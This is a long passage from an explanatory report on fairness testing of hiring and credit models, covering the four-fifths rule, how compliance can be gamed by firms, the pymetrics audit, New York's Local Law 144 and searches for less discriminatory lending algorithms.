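The measurement period matters as much as the confidence level. The employer with 500 applicants per group each year and a true ratio of 0.96 has about a 5% chance of measuring a ratio below 0.80 for B over the year. If it tests every quarter, with 125 applicants per group, the chance is about 20% each time, and it will probably see at least one failure a year. Testing less often causes fewer false alarms but lets a real change go unnoticed for longer.

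The developer must also decide which results justify retraining. For the same employer, a yearly ratio of 0.85 would be unremarkable, since chance alone would produce a ratio that low about one year in seven. A ratio as low as 0.75 would occur by chance only about once in 75 years, so it would probably mean the applicants had changed, and the model might need retraining.

The guidelines suggest a period of a year or less but set no schedule for re-testing a model. Newer laws that require audits of algorithms are typically vague about which analyses to run, according to Raghavan and Kim. A developer should therefore fix the confidence level, the period and the test dates before using the model. Otherwise the company can wait for the results and report only the period in which the model passed, much as it could choose a test set on which the model does well.

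## Testing whether a compliant model serves the rule's purpose

A model can comfortably exceed a ratio of 0.80 on new applicants and still be a bad way to choose employees. The purpose of the four-fifths rule was to help officials find unnecessary barriers to work, but the ratio only compares selection rates. A developer has to check separately whether the people selected can do the job and what happens to them afterwards.

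### Random selection

Raghavan and Kim point out that purely random predictions pass any test that compares selection rates, at least in the long run, because the test uses only the model's decisions and each applicant's group.

A model can select from two groups at the same rate while choosing effectively at random within one of them. Suppose half the applicants in each of groups A and B would do well in a job, and a model selects a quarter of each group. Of the people it selects from A, 90% do well. The training data included few people from B, so the model has learned nothing useful about them, and only 50% of those it selects do well. The ratio of selection rates is 1.00, yet a strong applicant from B has no better chance of being selected than a weak one. A supervisor who sees half the recruits from B fail may also wrongly conclude that the group is less capable.

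Comparing predictions with outcomes on held-out data, separately for each group, tests whether a compliant model serves the rule's purpose. Precision is the share of selected people who do well, which is 90% for A and 50% for B. Recall is the share of people who would do well that the model selects, which is 45% for A and 25% for B. The model is no better than chance for B, because a lottery that selected a quarter of all applicants would also have a recall of 25%.

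### A cutoff where the groups happen to match

Most models score each applicant and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. The table shows how many of 100 applicants in each group a model would select.

| Cutoff | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 25 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 70 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 75 | 55 | 0.73 |

An employer who cared only about the ratio could set the cutoff at 70 and report perfect balance. Training a model to meet the ratio can produce the same pattern. The easiest way to raise B's selection rate is usually to move B's applicants from just below the cutoff to just above it, and raising their scores further does not improve the ratio.

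The rest of the ranking matters if anyone uses it. If a recruiter works down the list and has time for 35 interviews, 25 go to applicants from A and 10 to applicants from B, a ratio of 0.40. Raghavan and Kim note that some employers interview in rank order until they make an offer, while others treat the score as one consideration among many. In both cases, the ratio at a cutoff does not describe how the employer chooses.

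An auditor can check the model by recalculating the ratio at every cutoff the employer might use and at the point where interviews actually stop. An unequal ranking is a reason to examine the outcome data, but it does not prove a fault by itself, because it may reflect a real difference in how likely people are to succeed.

### Lowering the better-off group's rate

Selection rates of 50% and 40% have a ratio of 0.80, and so do rates of 5% and 4%, so a constraint on the ratio doesn't determine how high the rates are. As the example with 1,000 applicants showed, training meets the constraint by making the changes that reduce accuracy least, which can mean raising B's rate, lowering A's, or both.

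Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call a loss to the better-off group "levelling down" when it is not needed to help anyone else. They ran the introductory example from Fairlearn's user guide on the Adult income data, with a more complex model than the guide uses. Under each of the three definitions of equality they tried, the gap closed because the better-off group did worse and the worse-off group did better. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360, on German credit data, had the same result.

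Whether this is objectionable depends on what the model allocates. If an employer has 60 jobs, an extra job for someone from B has to come from someone else. In medical screening, lowering one group's detection rate may not help the other group. Suppose a model catches 80% of future lung cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients. The developer adjusts it to flag more Black patients and raises their rate to 70%, but going further would cause too many false alarms. Lowering the rate for white patients to 70% would close the gap, but the model would miss ten more cancers in every 100 white patients who develop the disease, and no Black patient would benefit.

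Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of limiting the gap between groups. On the Adult data, this raised the women's rate to the men's without lowering the men's. A minimum rate usually reduces accuracy more than an ordinary constraint does for the same reduction in the gap. The researchers showed the results only on training data.

A stricter constraint can hurt the group it is meant to help. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) gradually tightened a classifier's covariance limit, which Zafar and colleagues use as a stand-in for the ratio, and counted the favourable decisions in each group. Over some ranges, tightening the limit made the classifier's training objective worse without changing any decisions. At other points, it removed a favourable decision without adding another. Hu and Chen also prove that a developer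 who always prefers the "fairer" classifier can end up with one that is worse for both groups and for the firm.

Hu and Chen treat every favourable decision as a benefit, although a loan that someone cannot repay is of little benefit to them. If the total number of places is fixed, the two groups cannot both lose places. But many models have no fixed total, and a report that gives only the ratio of selection rates would hide a loss to both groups. Comparing each group's selection rate with its rate under the unconstrained model, and counting how many people gained and lost, would reveal it.

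### Groups within groups

The agencies did not require employers to check combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show how large a disparity this can leave undetected. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a model selects all the Black men and white women and nobody else. The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but 0% for Black women.

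A model can also fail a combined group without such an odd pattern. Suppose each of the four groups has 100 applicants, and a model selects 50 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 32 Black women. The selection-rate ratio is 0.80 for both race and sex, so the model just passes both tests, but the selection rate for Black women is only 0.64 times the rate for white men.

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), by the same researchers, looked for the problem in real data. They trained simple models on four datasets, about crime, law students, school pupils and income, and constrained the false positive rate. This rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model wrongly labels as having it. On three of the datasets, constraining one characteristic at a time left much larger disparities in subgroups than constraining the subgroups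 directly. On the law student data, the simpler constraint did almost as well.

Protecting subgroups reduced accuracy by different amounts on different datasets. The researchers measured each disparity as the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population. On the crime data, they cut the largest disparity from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population, those values correspond to gaps in false positive rates of 26 percentage points and less than five. The error rate rose from 12% to 16%. On the school data, removing the measured disparity raised the error rate by about two percentage points. All these figures come from the training data, so the disparities could be larger on new data.

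An employer that records only race and sex can check every combination in a small table, but 18 yes-or-no characteristics produce more than 260,000 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often find it in practice. To do this, the auditor trains a second model to find the people the first model treats worst, using only their protected characteristics. The training method that Kearns and colleagues propose repeats this search and adjusts the first model each time it finds such a group.

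Weighting a gap by subgroup size can hide a large gap in a small subgroup. If a model selects 25% of applicants overall but nobody from a subgroup that makes up 1% of them, the weighted disparity in selection rates is only 0.0025. An auditor should therefore look at the raw rates too, although rates for very small groups vary a lot by chance. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recommends checking combined groups alongside the usual tests, which seems right, since passing one kind of test does not guarantee passing the other.

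### Steps that pass separately

Hiring usually takes several steps, often with software from different vendors. Suppose 2,000 people from each group apply for a job. A program that reads CVs keeps 800 from A and 680 from B, a ratio of 0.85. An online test then passes 400 of the 800 and 289 of the 680, which is 50% and 42.5%, and again a ratio of 0.85. Both vendors can truthfully report that their product satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the employer has selected 20% of A and 14.45% of B, and the overall ratio is

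0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72

A third step with the same ratio would lower the overall ratio to 0.61. For the overall ratio to be 0.80, each step would need a ratio of about 0.89 if there were two steps, or about 0.93 if there were three. A vendor can't calculate the required ratio without knowing about the other steps, so the employer has to do it.

To test this, the employer can follow applicants from the first step to the final decision. A later step can offset an earlier one, but under *Connecticut v. Teal* a good overall ratio is not a defense for a bad step, so the employer also needs the ratio for each step.

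### Choosing the test data

A developer can make a failing model pass by changing the test data. Suppose a model selects 25% of test applicants from group A and 60 of 400 (15%) from group B, a ratio of 0.60. If the developer adds 25 very well qualified people from B to the test data and the model selects them all, the selection rate for B rises to 85 of 425 (20%) and the ratio to 0.80. Real applicants from B have no better chance than before. Raghavan and Kim describe this tactic and warn that a firm facing a significance test could use a small dataset, in which even a large gap may not be statistically significant.

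The same thing can happen without any intent to deceive. Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), compare it to "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until a result looks significant. They used Fairlearn to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women in four types of model, and repeated the training with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. On mortgage records from Boston, logistic regression had the largest average gap, 20 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the other types. But on one division its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. On German credit data, its average gap was also the largest, at 9.2 points, but on one division it had the smallest, at 0.8. A developer who had tried only one of these two divisions would have picked, in good faith, the type of model with the largest average gap.

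Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers repeat the test over many splits of the data, record every analysis, and register planned tests in advance. They also want customers to be able to test a model on their own data, which would help when applicants differ from those in the developer's sample.

A regulator could keep its own test set, but Raghavan and Kim doubt that this would work in hiring. Hiring models take different inputs, such as video interviews or questionnaires, so the regulator would have to collect new data for almost every product.

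Accuracy and the ratio should also be measured on the same people. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that selects only the people known to have succeeded in one dataset, and everyone in a second. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and has no disparity on the second, but it would be useless to an employer.

### Why the test makes a poor objective

Raghavan and Kim trace these problems to the timing of the test. A court or agency looking back at a hiring process knows who applied and whom the employer selected, but nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have performed. Without that information, comparing selection rates is a reasonable first step.

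A developer does not know who will apply in the future but has training data that include outcomes for past employees. A developer who looks only at selection rates ignores those outcomes, which are the most useful information available. Training a model to meet the four-fifths ratio also makes it hard for a plaintiff to establish a prima facie case, so the employer may never have to justify the model. Henry Chambers, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2024, called one possible result "lose-lose," in which the tool passes the four-fifths rule but still discriminates and does not help the employer hire better people.

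Raghavan and Kim would keep the selection-rate tests and add three checks before anyone uses a model. The first is predictive validity, or how well the model predicts outcomes overall. The second is differential validity, or whether it predicts better for some groups than for others, as in the partial lottery example. The third is subgroup calibration, or whether people with the same score succeed at the same rate in every group. If 60% of people in group A with a certain score succeed, but 75% of people in group B with the same score do, the model underrates people in group B. Correcting this would raise group B's selection rate and make the model more accurate.

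Calibration can conflict with the ratio, however. Suppose a developer reaches a ratio of 0.80 by training a model that gives people from B higher scores than their records alone would justify. If the records are sound, people from B will then succeed less often than people from A with the same score, and the model will fail the calibration check because of the change made to meet the constraint. An auditor should also run the check on the unconstrained model to see how much of the miscalibration the constraint caused. The employer then has to judge whether calibration or the ratio matters more.

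Raghavan and Kim do not think passing all these checks should protect a firm from later claims. If it did, firms would have even more reason to choose convenient data.

### In defence of comparing selection rates

Checks that use outcomes are only as reliable as the recorded outcomes. Suppose 60% of employees from group B do well, but biased supervisors give good ratings to only 45%. A model trained on those ratings will predict about 45%, and it will look well calibrated because its predictions are checked against the same ratings. Comparing selection rates doesn't rely on the ratings, so it can still show that the model rejects too many people from group B. Raghavan and Kim consider this an advantage. To look for biased records, they suggest training a separate model for each group and checking whether similar people have different recorded outcomes, but researchers have developed this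 method mainly for simple linear models.

Accurate records can also hide discrimination. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a firm that prefers white salespeople because its customers buy more from them. Under the paper's analysis, this is disparate treatment even if an algorithm chooses without data on race. A model trained on sales could pass every validity and calibration check because its predictions would be correct. A gap in selection rates would at least prompt someone to look for its cause.

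Comparing selection rates also gives firms a reason to look for models with smaller disparities, as some lenders now do routinely. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists. Finding one may be harder, since the alternative models that Laufer and colleagues generated at random only sometimes reduced the disparity on new data without performing worse.

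The last argument applies to the constraint itself. An outsider with access to the training code, such as a plaintiff's expert, can inspect the constraint, whereas a manager who quietly balances a shortlist leaves no such record.

These are good reasons to measure selection rates, and even Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity measures as a warning that something may be wrong. They are weaker reasons to train a model until its selection rates no longer trigger that warning. Biased ratings are a reason to find better ratings. A constraint at 0.80 would leave the biased ratings in place and remove the gap that might have led someone to notice them.

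### Checks for a finished model

Someone judging a finished model could work through these checks in order. The data come first because every other result depends on them.

1. Find out who chose the test data, whether anyone added to them, and how many models and divisions of the data the developer tried. If possible, use applicants who played no part in building the model.
2. Get the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group, with and without the constraint.
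3. Compare predictions with outcomes in each group, and with what a lottery would achieve.
4. Check whether the same score leads to the same rate of success in each group, and ask who recorded the outcomes.
5. Recalculate the ratio at other cutoffs, and at the point in the ranking where the employer stops.
6. Calculate selection rates for combined groups, such as Black women.
7. Multiply the ratios of all the steps, from application to job offer.
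8. Repeat the selection-rate checks on real applicants once the model is in use.

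## Hiring tools built to pass the four-fifths test

Few vendors of hiring software publish enough for an outsider to run those checks. In April 2019, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues narrowed a list of 322 recruitment companies to 18 that sold algorithmic assessments such as games, questionnaires and video interviews, then read everything on those companies' websites (*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2019). Fifteen of the 18 mentioned bias, adverse impact or compliance, but only HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics referred to the four-fifths rule.

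In 2019, the vendors' websites gave even less information about validation than about fairness. Five vendors mentioned validation, and two of those only claimed to have done it. Of the three vendors that cited the four-fifths rule, only pymetrics offered any evidence of validation, a small case study. Raghavan and colleagues acknowledge that vendors may do more than they publish.

Vendors that do enforce the ratio usually remove inputs and rebuild the model until it passes. According to Raghavan and Kim, methods that build the ratio into training but hide group membership from the finished model are not widely used. One obstacle is a lack of data, because vendors often train on a client's current employees, and the client may not want to disclose their race or sex.

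### How pymetrics built a model

The best-documented case is pymetrics, a company founded in 2013. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes its method. An employer asked its best performers in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, to play 12 online games adapted from psychology experiments. In the code that the researchers examined, the games produced 64 measurements of how each person played.

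A pymetrics data scientist then assembled two more sets of players from the company's database. The first represented ordinary applicants, and the model learned to distinguish the employer's best performers from them. The second was used only to test selection rates. It usually had more than 10,000 people who had volunteered their race and sex, with equal proportions of each protected group.

The software searched combinations of the measurements, training a model on each and calculating its ratios on the test group. The ratio at the 70th-percentile cutoff guided the search. A finished model's ratios had to exceed 0.80 at both the 50th and 70th percentiles, the usual boundaries for "recommended" and "highly recommended". The data scientist could also manually remove measurements that correlated with race or sex. Among the models that passed, pymetrics used the one that predicted best.

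The model did not use applicants' race or sex as inputs, but the measurements it did use were chosen partly based on the ratio. Legally, this falls somewhere between using group data in training and using it to choose among finished models.

If no model passed, pymetrics could go back to the client and reconsider which employees counted as high performers. This might correct a biased definition of good work, or replace a sound definition with one that made the ratio easier to meet. If pymetrics found no acceptable model, it abandoned the attempt.

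### The 2020 audit

In 2020 pymetrics hired computer scientists at Northeastern University to check that its software did this. The contract required pymetrics to pay the university $104,465 in three instalments. The auditors say they received all the money before delivering their findings, and they kept the right to publish unfavourable results. Four of the resulting paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though they did not write the audit's methods or results.

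The auditors examined the source code, records from seven client projects and the full data from one of them. They confirmed that the code calculated the ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories, and that the models did not use demographic data as inputs. They also tried to trick the system with fake employee data, for example by over-representing white men. The software either still found a model that passed the four-fifths test or found none that did.

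The main weakness was the risk of human error, because the software did not stop a data scientist from uploading a model without testing it. Instead, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

The auditors also found that Black players had more missing data than other groups. The software filled each gap with the median for all players, which could misrepresent a group that played differently. The auditors then tried six other ways of filling the gaps in the test data. The model still passed at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile, but an employer that wanted only the top tenth could not have relied on that result.

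According to the full report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that model used 44 of the 64 measurements and was 72% accurate at distinguishing the client's best employees from other people who had played the games. This accuracy does not show that applicants with high scores would do the job well.

The auditors did not investigate whether pymetrics' games measured anything relevant to work, though they saw a confidential presentation on validation and urged the company to publish the results. They agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule. They also left out customised models and the company's yearly checks on real applicants.

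Combined groups such as Black women were excluded too, although pymetrics had expressed an interest in them. According to the paper, this was because choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise could lead to a legal dispute. If the agencies withdraw the four-fifths rule, a vendor that gives up accuracy to reach 0.80 will face the same risk.

### What happened with real applicants

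*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all scored by pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all of them, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

The results for individual positions were worse. The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant, after correcting for the number of positions tested. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% met both conditions. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group in each of these positions, another 11,513 of their applications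 would have gone forward. About 5% of positions had adverse impact against Asian applicants.

The audit and the later study are compatible, because the auditors examined how pymetrics tested its models before release, on a group that pymetrics had assembled. The auditors had warned that this group might differ from the applicants for a particular job. Some models may also have been too close to the threshold. Suppose a model's true selection rates are 58% for white applicants and 47.6% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.82. With 1,000 white and 300 Black applicants, the measured ratio has about a one in three chance of falling below 0.80, and the gap would then also be statistically significant.

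Bommasani and colleagues do not establish which explanation is right, and their figures do not show whether pymetrics later replaced the failing models. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

The researchers also tracked individuals across employers. A selection-rate ratio doesn't measure this, so a vendor could meet the ratio at every employer and still repeatedly shut out the same people. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, more than expected if the decisions were independent. One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so similar models scored the same data repeatedly.

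Neither the auditors nor the researchers had data on job performance, so two unusually detailed studies of one vendor do not show whether its recommendations helped employers hire better people.

### What a better ratio costs

Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, measured the downside of changing the training data to raise the selection-rate ratio. They used records of 2,501 applicants to a US service company. The company had advanced 60% of white applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants to the next stage. The models predicted those decisions from a questionnaire, transcripts of recorded interviews, or both.

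Before training, the researchers added copies or synthetic versions of successful Black and Hispanic applicants until the groups' pass rates reached a chosen ratio. They left the test data unchanged. They trained 9,702 models across different algorithms, inputs and ratios. The table shows the most accurate type of model for each set of inputs when half the test applicants pass.

| Inputs | Pass rates in training data | Accuracy | Black–white ratio | Hispanic–white ratio |
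|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Original | 60.2% | 0.627 | 0.674 |
| Questionnaire | Equal | 58.7% | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| Interview | Original | 69.6% | 0.712 | 0.625 |
| Interview | Equal | 69.7% | 0.742 | 0.647 |
| Both | Original | 70.6% | 0.715 | 0.611 |
| Both | Equal | 69.3% | 0.747 | 0.649 |

Equalising the training data reduced accuracy only slightly, but none of these models reached a ratio of 0.80. Adding more successful minority applicants had a larger effect. When their pass rates in the training data were 1.4 times the white rate, the average questionnaire model reached ratios of about 0.84 and 0.85. Its accuracy was only 54.4%, while rejecting everyone would have been 50.6% accurate.

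Accuracy here means agreement with the company's past decisions. A model that reproduced those decisions perfectly would also reproduce their ratios of 0.77 and 0.62. Hickman and colleagues had no job performance data for the people hired, so they could not tell how much of the lost accuracy was a real loss to the employer.

Industrial psychologists call the underlying problem the diversity–validity dilemma. Tests of reasoning often predict job performance well but produce large score gaps between groups, while personality tests tend to produce smaller gaps but predict less well. An employer that uses both must decide how much weight to give each.

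Suppose a reasoning test has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance and a gap of one standard deviation between two groups, while a personality test has a correlation of 0.3 and a gap of 0.1 standard deviations. If the tests are uncorrelated within each group and half of the higher-scoring group passes, the options look like this.

| Weight on the reasoning test | Correlation with performance | Adverse impact ratio |
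|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 13% | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.92 |

A psychologist who plots these points can see that lowering the weight from 63% to 50% loses almost no predictive power, while reaching a ratio of 0.80 loses more than a third of it. The employer might stop at 50% or look for a better test. A program constrained to 0.80 would return something close to the fourth row, and nobody would see the other rows.

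Machine learning can also trace such a curve, with many more inputs. Rottman and colleagues did this with recorded video interviews in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (2023). One of their methods removed inputs that both widened the group gap and weakened prediction, which is more selective than what vendors usually do. The other kept the inputs and added a penalty for group differences to the training objective. Both reduced the gap while largely preserving validity, but the penalty worked better. This makes sense because an input can improve prediction while also adding to the disparity, and a penalty can reduce its weight without discarding it. Several of the researchers worked at HireVue, which sells such interviews, so independent replication would be valuable.

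### New York's published ratios

Vendors used to decide for themselves what counted as an audit. According to HR Brew (2022), pymetrics had computer scientists test its engineering, HireVue hired consultancies to assess bias and validity, and Humanly had an outside firm check its chatbot's vocabulary.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an annual independent audit of software that employers use to substantially assist or replace hiring or promotion decisions. Employers must then publish selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law does not set a minimum impact ratio or require evidence of validity, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50, keep using the tool, and still comply with the law.

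The published ratios depend on what the auditor counts as selection. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which covered pymetrics, counted everyone with a "fit score" of at least 50 as selected. The resulting ratios measure the software's recommendations, so they would not show whether an employer interviewed only people with much higher scores.

The city also lets a vendor combine data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all positions into one calculation, the same method that gave a reassuring ratio of 0.90 for the pymetrics data. They recommend calculating a separate ratio for each position.

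For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such software and each employer decides whether its software plays a large enough role to be covered. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

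At least some vendors had already adopted 0.80, although the city did not. In a marketing paper, pymetrics (2023) said it adjusted every algorithm to comply with EEOC rules. An employer with a ratio below 0.80 also has reason not to publish it, since a plaintiff could use it as evidence. The 18 published reports are therefore a poor guide to the ratios of hiring software in general.

### Language models and the Workday case

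Removing inputs is practical when a model has 64 named measurements, but a language model that reads a whole résumé has no such list. Deleting the applicant's name still leaves schools, clubs and wording. Raghavan and Kim add that some of these systems summarise or extract information instead of scoring applicants, so there may be no selection rate to test.

Experiments with language models have found bias in both directions. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used language models to match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave newer chat models realistic details about the employer and the job. These models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. A vendor therefore cannot assume that a ratio measured with one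 model or prompt will hold for another.

An auditor can still query the model. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, alters a person's protected characteristics and their known proxies, rescores the person and flags any decision that changes. In tests on census and criminal justice data, correcting the flagged decisions raised the ratio substantially but did not bring it to legal parity. The remaining features, which in the census data included education and weekly working hours, also correlated with group membership. The same limit would probably apply to résumés, where proxies are harder to list.

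The most prominent lawsuit over hiring software concerns age, which these ratio tests usually omit. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening software from Workday, which many large employers use, discriminated against him and other older applicants. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, so a vendor may be directly liable for its product. In 2025 the court granted preliminary certification of a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over. This allows them to receive notice of the case and join it, but it is not a finding that the software discriminated.

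The 1978 Guidelines do not cover age discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not require ratios by age. The pymetrics auditors checked only sex, race and ethnicity, so a model could have passed every test they examined while rejecting most applicants over 40.

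## Credit scoring and the search for less discriminatory models

US lenders check their credit models with the same adverse impact ratio that hiring vendors use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in all lending, and the Fair Housing Act forbids it in mortgages, but no lending rule sets a threshold for the ratio as the four-fifths rule does in hiring.

Financial regulators routinely inspect lenders and can send examiners whether or not they suspect discrimination. Employers face no such routine inspection, and the EEOC mostly acts on complaints from workers. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test their models. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. One lawyer said the team looked for fairer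 models more to avoid an unpleasant examination than to avoid a lawsuit.

### Approval ratios and average scores

In lending, the selection rate is usually the share of applicants the lender approves. Many lenders also calculate the standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Unlike the adverse impact ratio, it does not depend on a cutoff. In the earlier example of two groups whose test scores were half a standard deviation apart, lowering the pass mark raised the ratio from 0.37 to 0.87, but the standardised mean difference would have stayed at 0.5. Lenders can therefore use it to detect a gap that a low cutoff hides, and they can also apply it to interest rates.

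Both measures require knowing each applicant's group, which lenders generally do not know outside mortgage lending. They estimate race from surname and address, a method that spread after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, described it in a 2014 paper. Errors in these estimates can matter near a threshold. Suppose a lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a true ratio of 0.75. If 20% of the people it labels as B really belong to A, and 5% of those it labels as A really belong to B, it will measure approval rates of 79% for A and 64% for B, a ratio of 0.81.

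Lenders also disagree about what to compare. One lawyer's institution compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considered the model low-risk if it did not make the existing disparities worse. A model can pass that test even when an equally accurate model would have much smaller disparities.

### Many models with the same accuracy

When a model has a large disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning an alternative that serves the same business need with a smaller disparity. Such alternatives often exist because equally accurate models can have quite different disparities, a phenomenon researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose two models each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants, but the first rejects 40 creditworthy people from group B and the second rejects only 20. A lender could switch to the second model without losing accuracy.

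Plaintiffs rarely have the data to find a less discriminatory alternative that could win them a disparate impact case. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore argues that companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find one.

Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed relied on a method called drop-one. The lender removes one input, retrains the model, measures accuracy and disparity, then puts the input back and removes the next. If leaving out the length of time at an address barely affects accuracy but raises the ratio from 0.78 to 0.83, the retrained model is a candidate replacement. This works reasonably well for a model with a dozen inputs. In a larger model, other inputs often carry the same information, so removing one changes little. Drop-one also tests only 30 alternatives for a model with 30 inputs, out of more than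 a billion combinations the lender could use.

A few lenders search more widely by training thousands of models with different inputs and settings, keeping those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best, and choosing the one with the smallest disparity. Some use demographic data only to compare the finished models, which is the easiest use of group data to defend. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, suggest first comparing different types of model, which takes less work than fine-tuning one type. They tried this on 2021 mortgage records and concluded that fairness metrics alone were not enough to choose between candidate models.

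Laufer and colleagues describe a third approach, by Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun, which uses a mixed-integer program. In this kind of optimisation problem, some unknowns can take any value and others must be whole numbers. In a linear credit model, which adds up weighted inputs such as income and debt, the weights can take any value, while each applicant's decision is 1 for approval or 0 for denial. The software looks for weights that reduce the disparity while limiting two error rates, the share of future defaulters the model approves and the share of good borrowers it denies.

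Because the program works with actual decisions, it does not need a smooth approximation of the approval rate. If the software runs to completion, it can also prove that no other linear model does better on the same data, which neither of the other methods can do. But the proof covers only that dataset, and future applicants may differ from the people in it.

### How far a search can go

A lender might argue that it cannot equalise approval rates without losing accuracy. If 90% of group A would repay and 80% of group B would, a perfectly accurate model approves exactly those people and has a gap of 10 percentage points. Laufer and colleagues worked out how accurate a model has to be before this argument holds. They score a model by

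U = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR is the share of good borrowers it approves, FPR is the share of future defaulters it approves, and λ is the weight on the second kind of result. A perfect model scores 1. They prove that an alternative with no gap and at least the same score exists unless the original model scores above

U* = 1 − min(n_A / n₊, λ × n_B / n₋) × (b_A − b_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and b_A and b_B are the groups' repayment rates, where b_A > b_B.

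With 600 people in A and 400 in B, 860 would repay and 140 would default. The least damaging way to close the perfect model's gap is to reject 60 people from A who would have repaid, or 7% of all good borrowers. If λ is 1, U* is therefore 1 − (600/860) × 0.10, or 0.93. Real credit models have a much lower U. When λ is 1, the highest U a model can reach at any cutoff is its Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, a standard measure in lending, and one vendor's example of a lender's existing model has a KS of 0.5.

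The proof therefore shows that a fairer model could exist, but it does not give the lender a model it can use. The alternative model in the proof can use each applicant's actual outcome, which no lender knows in advance.

A second possible excuse is that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof relates the problem to deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. With just 40 types of applicant, there are about a trillion ways to choose which types to approve. But they also show that a lender with full information about the population could efficiently get as close to the minimum disparity as it liked. If the law ignores trivial improvements, someone else's search is unlikely to find a model that counts against a lender that gets close enough.

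The simple random search described earlier had mixed results in their experiments. On the Adult income data, it reduced the gap in selection rates for decision trees by 4.5 percentage points. The gap fell by one point for random forests, which average many decision trees, and by 1.7 points for logistic regression, but performance improved slightly for random forests and worsened significantly for logistic regression. On the much smaller German credit data, where the original gap was already small, the search made no significant difference.

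### Why a formula cannot define the alternative

Laufer and colleagues argue against defining a less discriminatory algorithm as any model with at least the same accuracy and a smaller gap, because a plaintiff can nearly always build a model that meets this definition on existing data. For example, a large neural network can memorise who repaid. Developers normally catch this by testing on held-out data, but by the time of a trial the plaintiff may have seen all the data, leaving none for a fair test.

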